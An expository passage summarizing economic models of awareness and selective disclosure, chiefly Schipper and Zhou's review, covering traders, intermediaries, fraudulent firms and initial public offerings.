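To study disclosure, Schipper and Zhou give all traders the same signal, which they interpret differently depending on their awareness. Aware traders see the signal and the market price, and decide whether to tell the unaware traders what they have missed. For every signal, they disclose it when the price is "too low" or "too high" for that signal. At prices in between, they keep quiet, and the unaware traders remain unaware.

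Selective disclosure also occurs in other models that Schipper and Zhou review. In a 2020 model by Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni, financial intermediaries attract investors by telling them about new investment options, but when competition is limited, they mention only the very safe and the very risky ones. In another 2020 model, by Gui and colleagues, an honest firm competing with a fraudulent one may avoid educating too many naive investors, because its rival would then start competing for the sophisticated investors.

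Disclosure can also benefit the agent who makes it. As Schipper and Zhou describe, Carvajal and colleagues (2021) consider an entrepreneur about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Earlier research had found that fully disclosing *information* leads to the smallest offering. The offering can be larger when the entrepreneur fully discloses *awareness*, because investors who learn of a new risk can also find ways to share it.
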